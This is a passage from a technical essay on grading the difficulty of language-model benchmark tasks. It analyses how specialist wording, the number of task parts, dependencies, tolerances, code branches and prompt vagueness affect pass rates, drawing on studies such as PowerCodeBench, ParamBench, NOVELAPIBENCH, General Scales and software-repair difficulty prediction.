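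Both models could usually pick out a term's meaning but were poor at spotting jargon. The spotting test is an imperfect measure of the first step, because Keng and Sun define jargon as words that a layperson is unlikely to understand, and a solver can use "Dirichlet" correctly without any view on whether laypeople know it. Their study also covers only one pair of small models. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that specialist wording will be easier for a specialist model.

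Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, tested steps closer to the software. Their benchmark, PowerCodeBench, asks models to analyse electricity grids with a Python library called pandapower. Separately from the benchmark's tasks, Wu and colleagues wrote 2,080 short probes about the library's 275 documented functions and classes, in four layers:

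- Recognition: tell real function names from plausible fakes, with four options.
- Recall: write the function's full name and required parameters.
- Comprehension: answer multiple-choice questions about what the function does, what its parameters mean and what it returns.
- Application: write a short program that calls the function and runs.

Some of the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

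| Model | Recognition | Recall | Comprehension | Application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Knowing what a function is for is evidently much easier for language models than calling it correctly. Wu and colleagues regard nine of their ten open-weight models as large enough to deploy. Eight of the nine scored above 0.90 on comprehension, but none reached 0.50 on application (Qwen3-Coder scored 0.495). Two of the four closed models reached 0.50 on application.

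Most models scored far lower on recognition than on comprehension, even though recognition should be the easiest layer, so the layers do not form a scale of increasing difficulty. The question format explains at least part of this, because the fake names in recognition questions are deliberately plausible, while a function's real name often gives away its purpose in a comprehension question. An item about a rare term can thus look easy or hard depending on how the designer tests it.

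Of the four layers, recall had the highest rank correlation with first-attempt accuracy on the full tasks, at 0.93 across the ten open-weight models. The published scores give a correlation of 0.78 for each of the other three layers, but ten models are too few to establish that recall matters more. Larger models also tended to do better at everything, which alone would produce high correlations. Most of the models had low first-attempt accuracy, between 0% and 15%.

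Giving the models the missing knowledge is a more direct test. Wu and colleagues added selected pieces of the library's documentation to the prompt, and first-attempt accuracy rose from 4% to about 43% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and from 15% to about 57% for Qwen3-Coder 480B. Because the requests had not changed, much of the original difficulty lay in the library's names and conventions. The documentation may also have hinted at the method, since the researchers selected functions that each request seemed to need.

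Knowing which layer a model was weak in added little. Wu and colleagues compared documentation tailored to each model's probe scores with documentation that treated every model as equally weak in every layer. On 400 tasks and three models, the difference was −1.2 points with a 600-token limit and +1.1 points with an 800-token limit, both within the margin of error.

Benchmark designers can use the same approach to find out why a specialist term makes an item harder. They could test four versions of the rod task: one in plain words, one with "Dirichlet boundaries", one with that term and a one-line definition, and one with the term and a sample call to the right function. If the definition restores the pass rate, the models didn't know the term. If only the sample call helps, they probably understood the request but couldn't express it in the software, and the plain version is likely to be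 as hard as the one with the term alone.

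## Experiments that increase the number of parts to combine

Adding parts to a task gives a model more chances to fail, so the pass rate should fall. Under simple assumptions, we can calculate how fast it falls and which number of parts best distinguishes two models. In experiments, the pass rate falls in most cases, but the number of parts often explains only some of the decline.

### If parts fail independently

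Suppose a task has k parts, a model gets each part right with probability p, and success on one part has no effect on the others. The model then completes the whole task with probability p multiplied by itself k times, or p^k. For two models with p = 0.95 and p = 0.90, this gives:

| Parts | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 18 points |
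| 13 | 51% | 25% | 26 points |
| 30 | 21% | 4% | 17 points |
| 50 | 8% | 1% | 7 points |

Both pass rates fall with every added part, so grades based on the number of parts would always order these tasks correctly. But the gap between the models grows and then shrinks, much as it does with difficulty in item response theory. It peaks where the two pass rates fall equally fast:

k = ln(ln 0.90 / ln 0.95) / ln(0.95 / 0.90) ≈ 13.3

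The number of parts that best separates two models depends on how often each model gets a part right. For two models that get 99% and 98% of parts right, the gap in pass rates is widest at about 69 parts. The stronger model then passes about half of the tasks and the weaker one about a quarter, a gap of about 25 percentage points.

### What breaks the formula

A single misunderstanding can make a model get several parts of a task wrong. Suppose the weaker model still gets 90% of all parts right, but misunderstands 5% of tasks so badly that it gets every part wrong, and makes its other errors independently. It would then pass 47% of the 13-part tasks, compared with 25% if all its errors were independent. If all its errors came from misunderstanding whole tasks, it would pass 90% of tasks however many parts they had.

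Dependencies between parts lower the pass rate because the solver must also connect the parts correctly, so tasks with the same number of parts can differ in difficulty. Suppose a solver gets each part right 95% of the time and each connection right 98% of the time. It completes ten unconnected parts 60% of the time, ten parts in a chain 50% of the time, and ten parts in which every pair needs a connection 24% of the time. An early error that spoils later parts, such as a wrong heater power in the rod task, lowers partial credit but not an all-or-nothing pass rate, because the first error already fails the task.

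A model can also repair its errors if it gets feedback. If the weaker model finds and fixes half of its wrong parts, it ends up with 95% of all parts right, as many as the stronger model gets without feedback. Feedback can therefore change which of two models does better on long tasks.

### Counting the structure of a request

Designers also have to decide what to count as a part. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, count features of a tool call, which is a request that a model sends to other software. Their benchmark, ParamBench, has 1,022 calls to software that manages cloud networks. The model knows which tool to call and has to fill in the parameters. A script computes four scores for each call:

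- nesting, or how many layers deep the parameters go (a list inside an object inside a list, for example)
- the number of conditional fields, which depend on the value of another field
- the number of values that come from the output of earlier calls
- how deep those values sit in that output

A fixed rule then checks the levels in order and assigns the first one that fits:

| Level | Nesting | Conditional fields | Values from earlier calls | Calls |
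| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 0 | none | none | 102 |
| L2 | at most 1 | none | at most one, at the top layer of the output | 198 |
| L3 | at most 2 | none | any | 208 |
| L4 | at most 3 | at least one | any | 256 |
| L5 | all other calls | | | 258 |

The rule is easy to reproduce, but it sometimes gives a lower grade to a call with more parts. For example, adding a conditional field to a call with three layers of nesting and no conditional fields lowers it from L5 to L4. The labels also don't always seem to follow the rule. Yu and colleagues' worked example of an L5 call has four plain text values and no nesting, which the rule would put at L4 or lower. This may be because they planned many of the harder calls by giving each tool a level in advance.

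They give accuracy by level only for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. After fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled calls, it got 85% of L1 calls exactly right and none of the L5 calls. They then trained it further on its own most reliable answers and had it choose the best of several attempts. Together, these changes added nothing at L1, 3 percentage points at L2, 11 at L3, 5 at L4 and 12 at L5. The harder levels therefore separate the two versions better, although the gain at L5 is only about six calls out of 52.

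The same rule separated easy calls from hard ones much less clearly on API-Bank, an older set of tool calls, where Qwen3-8B scored between 81% and 88% at each of the first four levels. A call's level on this scale therefore does not determine how hard it is. One reason for the weaker result could be that the API-Bank calls are simpler in ways the rule ignores, such as using more familiar tools.

Four much larger models have only overall scores on ParamBench. With three worked examples in the prompt, they got between 34.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 41.3% (GPT-5.4) of calls exactly right. Yu and colleagues also report F1, a score that gives partial credit for each correct field:

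| Model | Whole call correct | Partial credit (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.5% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.9% | 78.9% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 80.9% |

Qwen-3.6-Plus got fewer fields right than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed at least as many calls. If fields failed independently, it should have completed far fewer. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in fewer calls, as happens when one mistake spoils a whole answer.

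ParamBench tests only some of the difficulty that comes from dependencies. The model receives the correct output of the earlier calls, so its mistakes never affect later ones. For the calls taken from real use, Yu and colleagues also trimmed this output to the fields that the next call needs. A model working on its own would have to find the right field among dozens.

### Counting the code around one function

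*NOVELAPIBENCH* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests the same API in tasks that need different amounts of surrounding code. An API here is a function or class that a software library offers to other programs. For most APIs, a language model wrote three tasks: an easy one with a direct call, a medium one with several steps, and a hard one in which the API is part of a larger feature. One API, for example, builds a filter that removes high frequencies from sound. The easy task is to build the filter and print some of its values. The hard task is to run several recordings through the filter in blocks and keep every fourth sample.

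Liu and colleagues checked these tiers in two ways before turning to model scores. They first measured the missing code for the 220 APIs that still had a task in every tier after filtering:

| Median per task | Easy | Medium | Hard | APIs where it rises at both steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 3 | 7 | 15 | 76% |
| Function calls | 3 | 6 | 9 | 53% |
| Loops, conditions and similar statements | 0 | 1 | 2 | 38% |

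The medians rise steadily, but for nearly half of the APIs the number of function calls does not increase at every step. The tiers correspond more closely to length than to the number of components.

Two people then ranked the three tasks for each of 50 APIs without seeing the tier labels. They agreed with the assigned order for 94.7% and 98.0% of pairs, but they saw the reference solutions and could have matched the order by comparing solution lengths. Both checks show that the tiers differ as the designers intended, but not that models do worse on the harder tasks.

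Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored lower on harder tiers. With full documentation for the API in its prompt, it passed 86.0% of easy tasks, 66.9% of medium ones and 44.4% of hard ones. The order was the same whatever documentation it received. These results support the order of the grades, but because they come from one model, they don't show whether the grades distinguish between models.

The predicted scores also depend heavily on what counts as a part. If each line of code is a part, a pass rate of 86% on three lines implies about 95% per line, and p^k then predicts 70% for seven lines and 47% for 15, close to the real scores. If each function call is a part, the same calculation predicts 74% for the medium tier and 64% for the hard one, which is far too high. The close fit for lines may be luck, since the medians cover only some of the tasks, but the comparison is a reason not to treat "number of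 components" as an obvious quantity.

Some features of the benchmark could make the fall look steeper or shallower than it is:

- The easy tier has 200 extra tasks for APIs that have no medium or hard task. Most come from a single library, so the tiers differ in subject as well as size.
- Liu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5-mini could solve it at least once in three attempts with the documentation. About 76% of the easy tasks and 64% of the hard ones survived this and the other filters, so the hard tier probably lost some of its hardest tasks.
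- The tests check that the program runs and calls the API correctly, but not that its final output is right. Longer programs have more room for errors that these tests miss.

### Counting results to combine

A third approach is to count how many results an agent must collect before it can answer. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests this on data from ultrasonic welding, which joins metal parts by vibration. The agent has to query existing software that classifies the condition of the welding tool in each weld, or cycle. Tier 1 tasks require the label of one cycle, and Tier 2 tasks require one quantity calculated from one cycle. Tier 3 tasks require combining results, usually from eight cycles, to answer questions such as "Which cycle is most worn?" The correct answers come from applying the stated rule to the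 software's own outputs, so any wrong answer is the agent's error and not the software's.

All six models were perfect on Tiers 1 and 2. On Tier 3 they made 18 attempts each at the original tasks, and 81 each at reworded versions of three of them:

| Model | Original tasks | Reworded tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 89% |
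| o4-mini | 94% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 54% |

Only tier 3 therefore separates any of these models, and it mainly separates the two GPT-4.1 models from the rest. Claude Opus 4.7's lower score on the reworded tasks is not good evidence that it is weaker than Haiku. All nine of its failures came from the task about the most worn cycle, where five cycles' probabilities of being worn differ by only a few parts in a billion, and these differences misled the model.

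GPT-4.1 scored 54% with eight cycles, which is too low to be explained by a small, independent risk of failure in each cycle. It passed all 81 attempts at reworded Tier 1 tasks, which suggests a success rate of at least 96% per cycle (a one-sided 95% bound, if the attempts are independent). It would then complete eight independent cycles at least 74% of the time.

The logs show a shared error instead. The software keeps only the last cycle that the agent loaded. The GPT-4.1 models often loaded all eight cycles at once and then asked for readings, so every reading came from the eighth cycle. The models then often answered with the first cycle on the list. Ajenifujah and colleagues replayed 15 failures in detail, and nine followed this pattern. When they later made GPT-4.1 send one request at a time, it passed 60 of 60 attempts at the original tasks, compared with 25 of 60 under the default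 setting. The number of parts had not changed, so most of the measured difficulty had come from how the model used the interface.

The number of results a task combines doesn't match its difficulty within Tier 3 either. The models passed all 18 attempts at counting how many of eight cycles had a low-confidence label, and 17 of 18 at comparing two cycles. A flaw in the counting task may explain this. The correct answer is zero, so an agent that read the same cycle eight times would also get it right. A designer who adds parts needs to check that the answer depends on all of them.

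### More targets and tighter tolerances

Benchmarks often change something else when they add parts. van Dijk and Vrkic (2026), in *SCIDESIGNBENCH*, ask models to design things that meet numerical targets, such as a drug dose that produces a given concentration in the blood. A simulator checks each design. Their benchmark has 520 tasks from 14 fields, in four levels:

| Level | Targets | Accepted error | System |
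| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 1 | 30% | simple |
| L2 | 2 | 25% | moderately complex |
| L3 | 3 or 4 | 20% | complex |
| L4 | all | 15% | most complex |

All three features change together, so if models do worse at L4, it is impossible to tell from the scores which one is responsible. Suppose a model's errors on each target are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20%. The model has about an 87% chance of getting within 30% of a single target. Adding three more targets lowers the chance of meeting them all to 56%. Tightening the tolerance to 15% for a single target lowers it to 55%, and doing both lowers it to 9%. The fall from 87% to 9% would look like strong evidence that combining parts is hard, although the stricter scoring contributes about as much as the added targets.

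Separating the effect of the tolerance from that of the more complex systems would take little work. The tolerance affects only the scoring if the prompt doesn't mention it, so a researcher could score the same designs at both 30% and 15%. Testing the effect of the more complex systems would require new tasks.

Van Dijk and Vrkic report scores by level for a Qwen3-8B model before and after they trained it with feedback from the simulators. In one set of tasks, the model modifies a drug molecule to change its properties. In the other, it modifies a molecule so that it binds better to a protein:

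| Task and model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug properties, before | 58% | 32% | 22% | 6% |
| Drug properties, after | 72% | 44% | 36% | 12% |
| Protein binding, before | 60% | 72% | 36% | 0% |
| Protein binding, after | 88% | 92% | 56% | 0% |

The levels order the drug-property tasks correctly. For protein binding, L2 was easier than L1 both times, and the two versions failed every L4 task, so L4 could not separate them. In each set, the gap between the versions is smallest at L4, the level a reader might expect to be most informative.

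On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 22.9% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0% when designing from scratch with only one try. When they could repair their designs over up to 20 rounds, with the simulator reporting which targets the last design had missed and by how much, they reached 71.5% and 60.5%. Some of the rise would come from having 20 tries even without feedback, but that doesn't easily explain why Claude gained so much more.

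Van Dijk and Vrkic also report results with up to five rounds, which are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 29.0% with one round to 66.5% with five. But the one-round score is an average over separate attempts, while the five-round score counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Without any feedback, three independent attempts, each with a 29% chance of success, would succeed at least once 64% of the time. Attempts at the same task are not independent, so the real chance would be lower, but the comparison clearly exaggerates the value of feedback.

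### Code with more branches

Parts can also be decisions that a solver has to follow. In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) asked two models what each of 300 short Python functions would return for a given input. They graded the functions mainly by cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decision points plus one, and by how deeply loops and conditions are nested. Functions with a complexity of 1 to 3 and at most one layer of nesting are in the low band, and those with a complexity of at least 7 or at least four layers of nesting are in the high band.

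| Model | Low (108 functions) | Medium (120) | High (72) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 93.5% | 80.0% | 52.8% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 87.0% | 69.2% | 47.2% |
| Gap | 6.5 points | 10.8 points | 5.6 points |

Accuracy fell by about 40 points for both models. The middle of the three gaps between them is the widest, as the p^k formula predicts, but the gaps differ by much less than the margin of error.

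The fall is large enough to be real, but complexity may not be the only cause. All 72 functions in the high band, and none in the low band, come from LeetCode (programming puzzles) or BigCodeBench-Hard (realistic tasks that use many library functions). The high band could therefore be harder because of its subject matter or the length of its functions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also scored higher on the LeetCode functions (65%) than on those from BigCodeBench-Hard (47%), even though a larger share of the LeetCode functions are in the high band. With 60 and 34 functions respectively, that difference could be chance. A better test would add branches to the same function while keeping its purpose and length as similar as possible.

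The drop in accuracy also depends on the type of question. On 60 of the functions, Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues asked about the function's purpose, the role of a variable or an unusual input instead of the output. Accuracy fell from 100% in the low band to 75% in the high band for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and from 90% to 60% for CodeLlama. Both drops were smaller than for predicting outputs. The researchers suggest that predicting an exact output requires getting every step right, while a model can often recognize a function's purpose from its overall shape. If so, extra branches count fully as parts only when the scored answer depends on following them.

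The set-up also made branches unusually hard to follow. When predicting outputs, the models were prompted to return only the final value, with no reasoning steps, and they could not run the code. An agent that can run Python would get most of these outputs by executing the function, so the number of branches would hardly matter.

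## Studies comparing assigned grades with measured difficulty

Researchers can also test a benchmark's existing difficulty grades by checking whether models do worse on tasks with higher grades. Grades based on the number of reasoning steps or the length of a text often fail this test. Ratings of several separate demands do much better, and keep some of their accuracy on benchmarks not used to fit the predictions.

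### Counting steps in financial regulation

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* introduces IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about texts from India's securities regulator and central bank, and grades each question by its number of reasoning steps. The 160 easy questions require one fact from the passage, the 182 medium questions require several clauses or a calculation, and the 64 hard questions require several regulations or complex arithmetic.

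Accuracy fell steadily from easy to medium to hard for only three of the twelve models. If the labels were unrelated to difficulty, each model would have a one-in-six chance of producing that order, so we would expect about two of the twelve to do so by luck. The paper treats the result as evidence about the labels, not the models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the sharpest of the three declines, from 83.1% on easy items to 68.8% on hard ones. Even this decline may be partly due to the scoring rule, which required answers to match a reference text closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro came tenth under that rule, with 76.1% overall, but came first, with 94.8%, when another language model judged the same answers.

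The type of question was a much better guide to difficulty. On average, the models correctly answered 91.5% of questions about contradictions, 84.0% of those about interpreting rules, 77.8% of those about dates and 67.2% of those involving calculations. The models largely agreed on this order (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

The contradiction questions may also help explain why the grades failed. The correct answer is "no" for 53 of the 62, so a model that always answers "no" would score 85.5%. Each question compares passages from two regulations, which suggests that many of them are graded hard. If so, the hard grade includes many questions that are easy to guess.

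All twelve models answered 143 of the benchmark's items correctly, and none answered another five correctly, so these 148 items (36.5%) do not separate any two models. An item that k models answer correctly separates k × (12 − k) of the 66 possible pairs, up to a maximum of 36 when k is 6. The 134 items that four to nine models answered correctly make up a third of the benchmark but account for 69% of all separations, and the labels are a poor guide to which items these are.

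### Human measures on six benchmarks

One benchmark with 64 hard items could be an exception. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, made a much larger comparison, using existing results from a public leaderboard. They fitted the Rasch model, described earlier, to each of six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
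| ARC | school science | 1,170 | 5,611 |
| BBH | mixed reasoning problems | 5,250 | 4,354 |
| GSM8K | school maths | 1,319 | 5,870 |
| MMLU-Pro | many academic subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 |
| MATH | competition maths | 1,324 | 4,437 |
| MuSR | reasoning about stories | 756 | 4,433 |

They then compared each question's measured difficulty with common indicators of difficulty. These included question and answer length, the number of reasoning steps for maths problems, and school grade or level where available. For ARC, they also had expert ratings and two scales of the thinking a question requires.

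Most of the rank correlations were weak, and some were negative. The two strongest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH and 0.49 for the number of steps on GSM8K. With a correlation of 0.49, if you pick two problems at random, the one with more steps is harder about two thirds of the time, so the number of steps is useful but still puts many pairs in the wrong order.

Neither the number of steps nor answer length predicted difficulty consistently. The number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty on MATH, and answer length had one of −0.28 on MMLU-Pro. This may be because GSM8K problems mostly need simple arithmetic, so each extra step adds a chance of error, while in competition maths a long routine calculation can be easier than a short solution that depends on an unusual idea.

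Unreliable difficulty estimates don't seem to explain why most of the human measures correlated weakly with measured difficulty. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups by measured difficulty, then tested Qwen3 models, which they had not used to estimate difficulty. These models' accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest. Measured difficulty therefore predicted the accuracy of new models, at least for large groups of questions.

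### Grades defined by results

If human measures predict difficulty so poorly, a designer could base the grades on model results instead. Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Beaver*, did this for a benchmark of faulty programs for graphics processors, which models have to repair in up to five attempts. They graded 208 tasks by how many of six models solved them, and also tested a seventh model, MiniMax-M2.7, that had no part in the grading:

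| Grade | Solved by | Tasks | Average of the six | MiniMax-M2.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | all six, in two attempts or fewer on average | 12 | 100% | 50% |
| L2 | all six, in more than two attempts on average | 0 | | |
| L3 | three to five models | 48 | 70% | 38% |
| L4 | one or two models | 57 | 23% | 5% |
| L5 | no model | 91 | 0% | 0% |

The six models' scores must fall from L1 to L5 because of how the grades are defined, even if every task is equally hard. Suppose that each of the six models has a 50% chance of solving any task, independently of the others. By luck, all six would solve 1.6% of the tasks, three to five would solve 64%, one or two would solve 33%, and none would solve the remaining 1.6%. The models would average 100%, 61%, 29% and 0% on these four groups. A new model with the same 50% chance would average 50% on every group.

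Testing the grades therefore requires models outside the original six. MiniMax, one such model, solved 18 of the 48 L3 tasks, three of the 57 L4 tasks and none of the 91 L5 tasks, so these three grades kept their order of difficulty. It solved six of the 12 L1 tasks, but 12 tasks are too few to tell whether L1 is easier than L3. Results from a single outside model are also limited evidence about the grades.

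The grades depend heavily on which models are tested. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the L4 tasks, while the next best model solved 19%. The published percentages imply that at least 31 of the 57 L4 tasks were solved only by GPT-5.4. If Li and colleagues had left it out, those tasks would have moved to L5. GPT-5.4's large lead on L4 tasks is therefore partly a result of using its own results to assign the grades.

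Measured difficulty also depends on the scoring rule. By default, a repaired program had to run at least 0.7 times as fast as a reference program. GPT-5.4 passed 55.5% of the benchmark with no speed requirement and 15.5% when programs had to run 1.5 times as fast as the reference. A stricter requirement would move many tasks to higher grades without changing their prompts.

LHAW's outcome classes, described earlier, are circular in the same way. Such grades can still be useful, for example to keep a set of tasks that current models fail.

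### Rating each demand separately

The best evidence for grading tasks in advance comes from Zhou and colleagues, who published the latest version of their General Scales work in *Nature* in April 2026. They rate each item on the 18 kinds of demand described earlier and learn from results how these affect each model. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o rates every item on the 18 rubrics, each of which describes every level and gives three example items for it. A further number records how hard the answer is to guess.
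2. Fifteen language models attempt all 16,108 items, which come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
3. For each model, a random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees) learns to estimate the chance of success from the 19 numbers.
4. The researchers test the predictions on items left out of the training data, and then repeat the procedure leaving out whole tasks or whole benchmarks.

The predictions are scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen item the model passes has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen item it fails. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

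Predictions based on the ratings had an average AUROC of about 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. The predicted probabilities were close to the actual success rates, with average errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 respectively. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Llama to predict success from the text of each question. Its AUROC was equally high on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and on new benchmarks it fell much further than the AUROC of the ratings-based predictions. Ratings of general demands therefore seem to transfer better to new tasks and benchmarks than patterns in the wording.

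One of their examples shows why a single difficulty scale would lose information. The model DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B scored 61.8% on the easy part of a maths olympiad benchmark and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The science questions require less reasoning than the olympiad problems but much more knowledge. A model with better reasoning and less knowledge could therefore score much lower on the science questions than on the maths.

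The scales also differ in how well they separate models. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues plotted models' success against demand, using only items on which no other demand was higher. The curves for identifying relevant information and for modelling other people's minds clearly separated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from the rest. Success fell much less sharply as items required more knowledge of social science.

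The AUROC figures may overstate how well the ratings would grade tasks within a single benchmark. The 20 benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-4o scored 98.9% on one about date arithmetic and 27.2% on one about chemistry. A predictor can therefore get a good AUROC partly by separating easy benchmarks from hard ones, even if it ranks items within each benchmark less well.

Specialist words may raise a task's ratings for knowledge, and extra parts may raise its ratings for reasoning or volume, but none of the 18 scales directly rates whether a request lacks a detail. Zhou and colleagues base the volume rating on the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Very few good items are at level 5 or above, so the scales need extending as models improve.

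### Can a language model assign the labels?

This method depends on GPT-4o's labels, and language models have a mixed record at judging difficulty. As described earlier, when GPT-4o mini was asked to write questions at ten difficulty levels, their actual difficulty was almost unrelated to the level requested.

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of five people on a sample of items. Agreement among the five people averaged 0.83 across the 18 scales, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The five then discussed their ratings to reach a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, and the lowest value on any scale was 0.75.

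GPT-4o mini had to write a new question with a chosen overall difficulty, while GPT-4o had to rate one specific demand of an existing question, using descriptions and examples for comparison. This difference suggests that designers who use a model to assign labels should ask it about specific demands and give it examples of each level.

The predictions on new tasks and benchmarks are stronger evidence for the labels than agreement with people, because human measures of difficulty often fail to predict how models perform. GPT-4o, which assigned the ratings, was also the most predictable of the 15 models, and it could have rated items partly by how hard they were for it. This is probably not the main reason, since GPT-4o was also the most predictable model for the two methods that used the question text and not its ratings.

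### Predicting which software repairs are hard

Designers can also calculate difficulty features with a script instead of relying on anyone's judgement. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, did this for 45,769 tasks in which an agent must fix a problem in an existing software project. The agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B, attempted each task 4.8 times on average. It solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt and never solved 32.5%.

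They used three groups of features. The first describes the reference solution, such as how many lines it deletes and how many separate places it edits. The second describes the project, such as its number of files and folders. The third describes the language of the prompt, including its length, the number of pronouns per sentence and the length of lists joined by "and". They then trained a predictor to tell whether the agent would solve a task at least once:

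| Features used | Number | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solution | 13 | 0.846 |
| Project | 14 | 0.839 |
| Prompt | 27 | 0.599 |
| Solution and project | 27 | 0.861 |
| All | 54 | 0.863 |

Prompt features added almost nothing to a predictor that already had the other two groups of features. The three most important features were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate edits and the average distance between edits. These results support grading by compositional complexity, if designers measure how scattered a solution is as well as how large it is.

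The result for project features is harder to interpret. Al-Haque and Johnson divided the data by task, so the predictor was usually trained on other tasks from the same project. There are about 29 tasks per project, and a project's numbers of files and folders can identify it. The predictor may therefore have learned which projects are hard for this agent, but not what makes an unfamiliar project hard. Leaving whole projects out of training, as Zhou and colleagues did with whole benchmarks, would test this.

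Prompt features seemed to matter more for tasks of medium difficulty. Al-Haque and Johnson calculated how much each feature contributed to each prediction. At least one prompt feature was among the five largest contributors for 70.3% of the tasks with a predicted chance of success near the average, compared with 26.8% of the tasks predicted to be easiest and 6.8% of those predicted to be hardest. Features of the solution and the project contributed most to the predictions for the easiest and hardest tasks.

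This pattern is weaker evidence that wording matters than it looks. Half of the 54 features describe the prompt, so if all features mattered equally, at least one prompt feature would rank in the top five about 97% of the time. Choosing tasks with average predictions also favours those where the effects of the solution and project features are small or cancel out. A prompt feature can then enter the top five without having a larger effect than usual. Even for these tasks, the largest contribution from the prompt was typically only 40% of the largest contribution from the solution or project.

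The study also doesn't test missing details. Its prompt features describe grammar, length and the links between sentences, but a short, clear sentence can still omit a fact the solver needs. The study tested only one agent, so its results can't show whether any of these features would separate stronger agents from weaker ones.

### Are longer prompts harder or easier?

Some benchmarks use prompt length as a sign of difficulty. In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) test agents on 220 web tasks, such as finding furniture for occasional guests in a tiny flat. Every task starts at level 1 and gains a level if the agent has to satisfy four or more conditions, and another if the instruction is longer than 170 characters. For Korean instructions, they first multiply the length by 2.2 because Korean text is more compact.

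Benchmarks that raise the grade by leaving out details conflict with the rule that adds a point for length, because their harder prompts are shorter. In Ho and colleagues' simulator tasks, for example, the hard briefs had lost half of their text. The two rules conflict even on the rod task. The original prompt has about 230 characters, so it gets the point for length. Removing the diffusivity, the insulated sides and the duration shortens it to about 150 characters, so it loses that point, although nobody could now solve it except by luck.

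Nam and colleagues found that success fell as their difficulty level rose. Their strictest measure requires an agent to complete the task, see all the required evidence and make no important claim beyond that evidence. Agents met this standard 43.2% of the time at level 1 and 33.8% at level 3. These figures seem to be averages for the three commercial agents, since the average for all six agents over the whole benchmark was about 26%.

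The levels combine instruction length with the number of conditions, so the fall doesn't show that longer instructions are harder. More conditions give an agent more to check, and under the strictest measure it fails if it misses any one of them. Al-Haque and Johnson measured length separately. In their study, prompt length ranked 20th of the 54 features, and its average contribution was about a ninth of the top feature's.

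Both rules could still be right about the tasks their designers had in mind. When two prompts ask for different things, the longer one often has more requirements, and meeting them all takes more work. If the prompts describe the same task with the same scoring rule, the extra length usually gives the solver more information. To distinguish these cases, a designer would have to count the solution's requirements separately from the details the prompt supplies, rather than rely on length alone.

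## Audits and usage data on whether vague tasks are hard or faulty

Benchmark designers disagree about whether a vague request makes a task harder or just unfair. Audits of coding benchmarks have found many tasks whose tests require something the prompt doesn't mention, so even capable models can fail them. But real requests are usually vague too. Whether a vague task is fair depends on what else the solver can consult, which answers the scorer accepts, and whether the solver can ask questions.

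### The case against vague prompts

*Good Benchmarks* argues that a task should be hard because of the work it requires, not because a fact is missing. It draws on the review of hundreds of tasks for Terminal-Bench, in which agents work at a command line. It says tasks that become trivial once well specified are a huge issue.

It suggests a rough test of whether a prompt is complete. Two experts read the prompt, and each writes a program to check solutions. If the prompt is well specified, any solution that passes one program also passes the other. The copper version of the rod task, with its half-degree tolerance, fails this test because the experts may use different handbooks.

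Reviewers sometimes call a task underspecified while its author insists that the missing detail is standard in the field. *Good Benchmarks* recommends adding the disputed fact to the prompt and running the task again. It considers a task that goes from very hard to very easy weak, whoever was right, because the task tested only whether the agent knew that fact. The check does show where the difficulty comes from, but this judgment goes too far, because finding the fact may be the skill the designer wants to measure. In Tang and colleagues' easy planning tasks, four models made perfect plans when given every fact, and differed only when they had to ask for facts.

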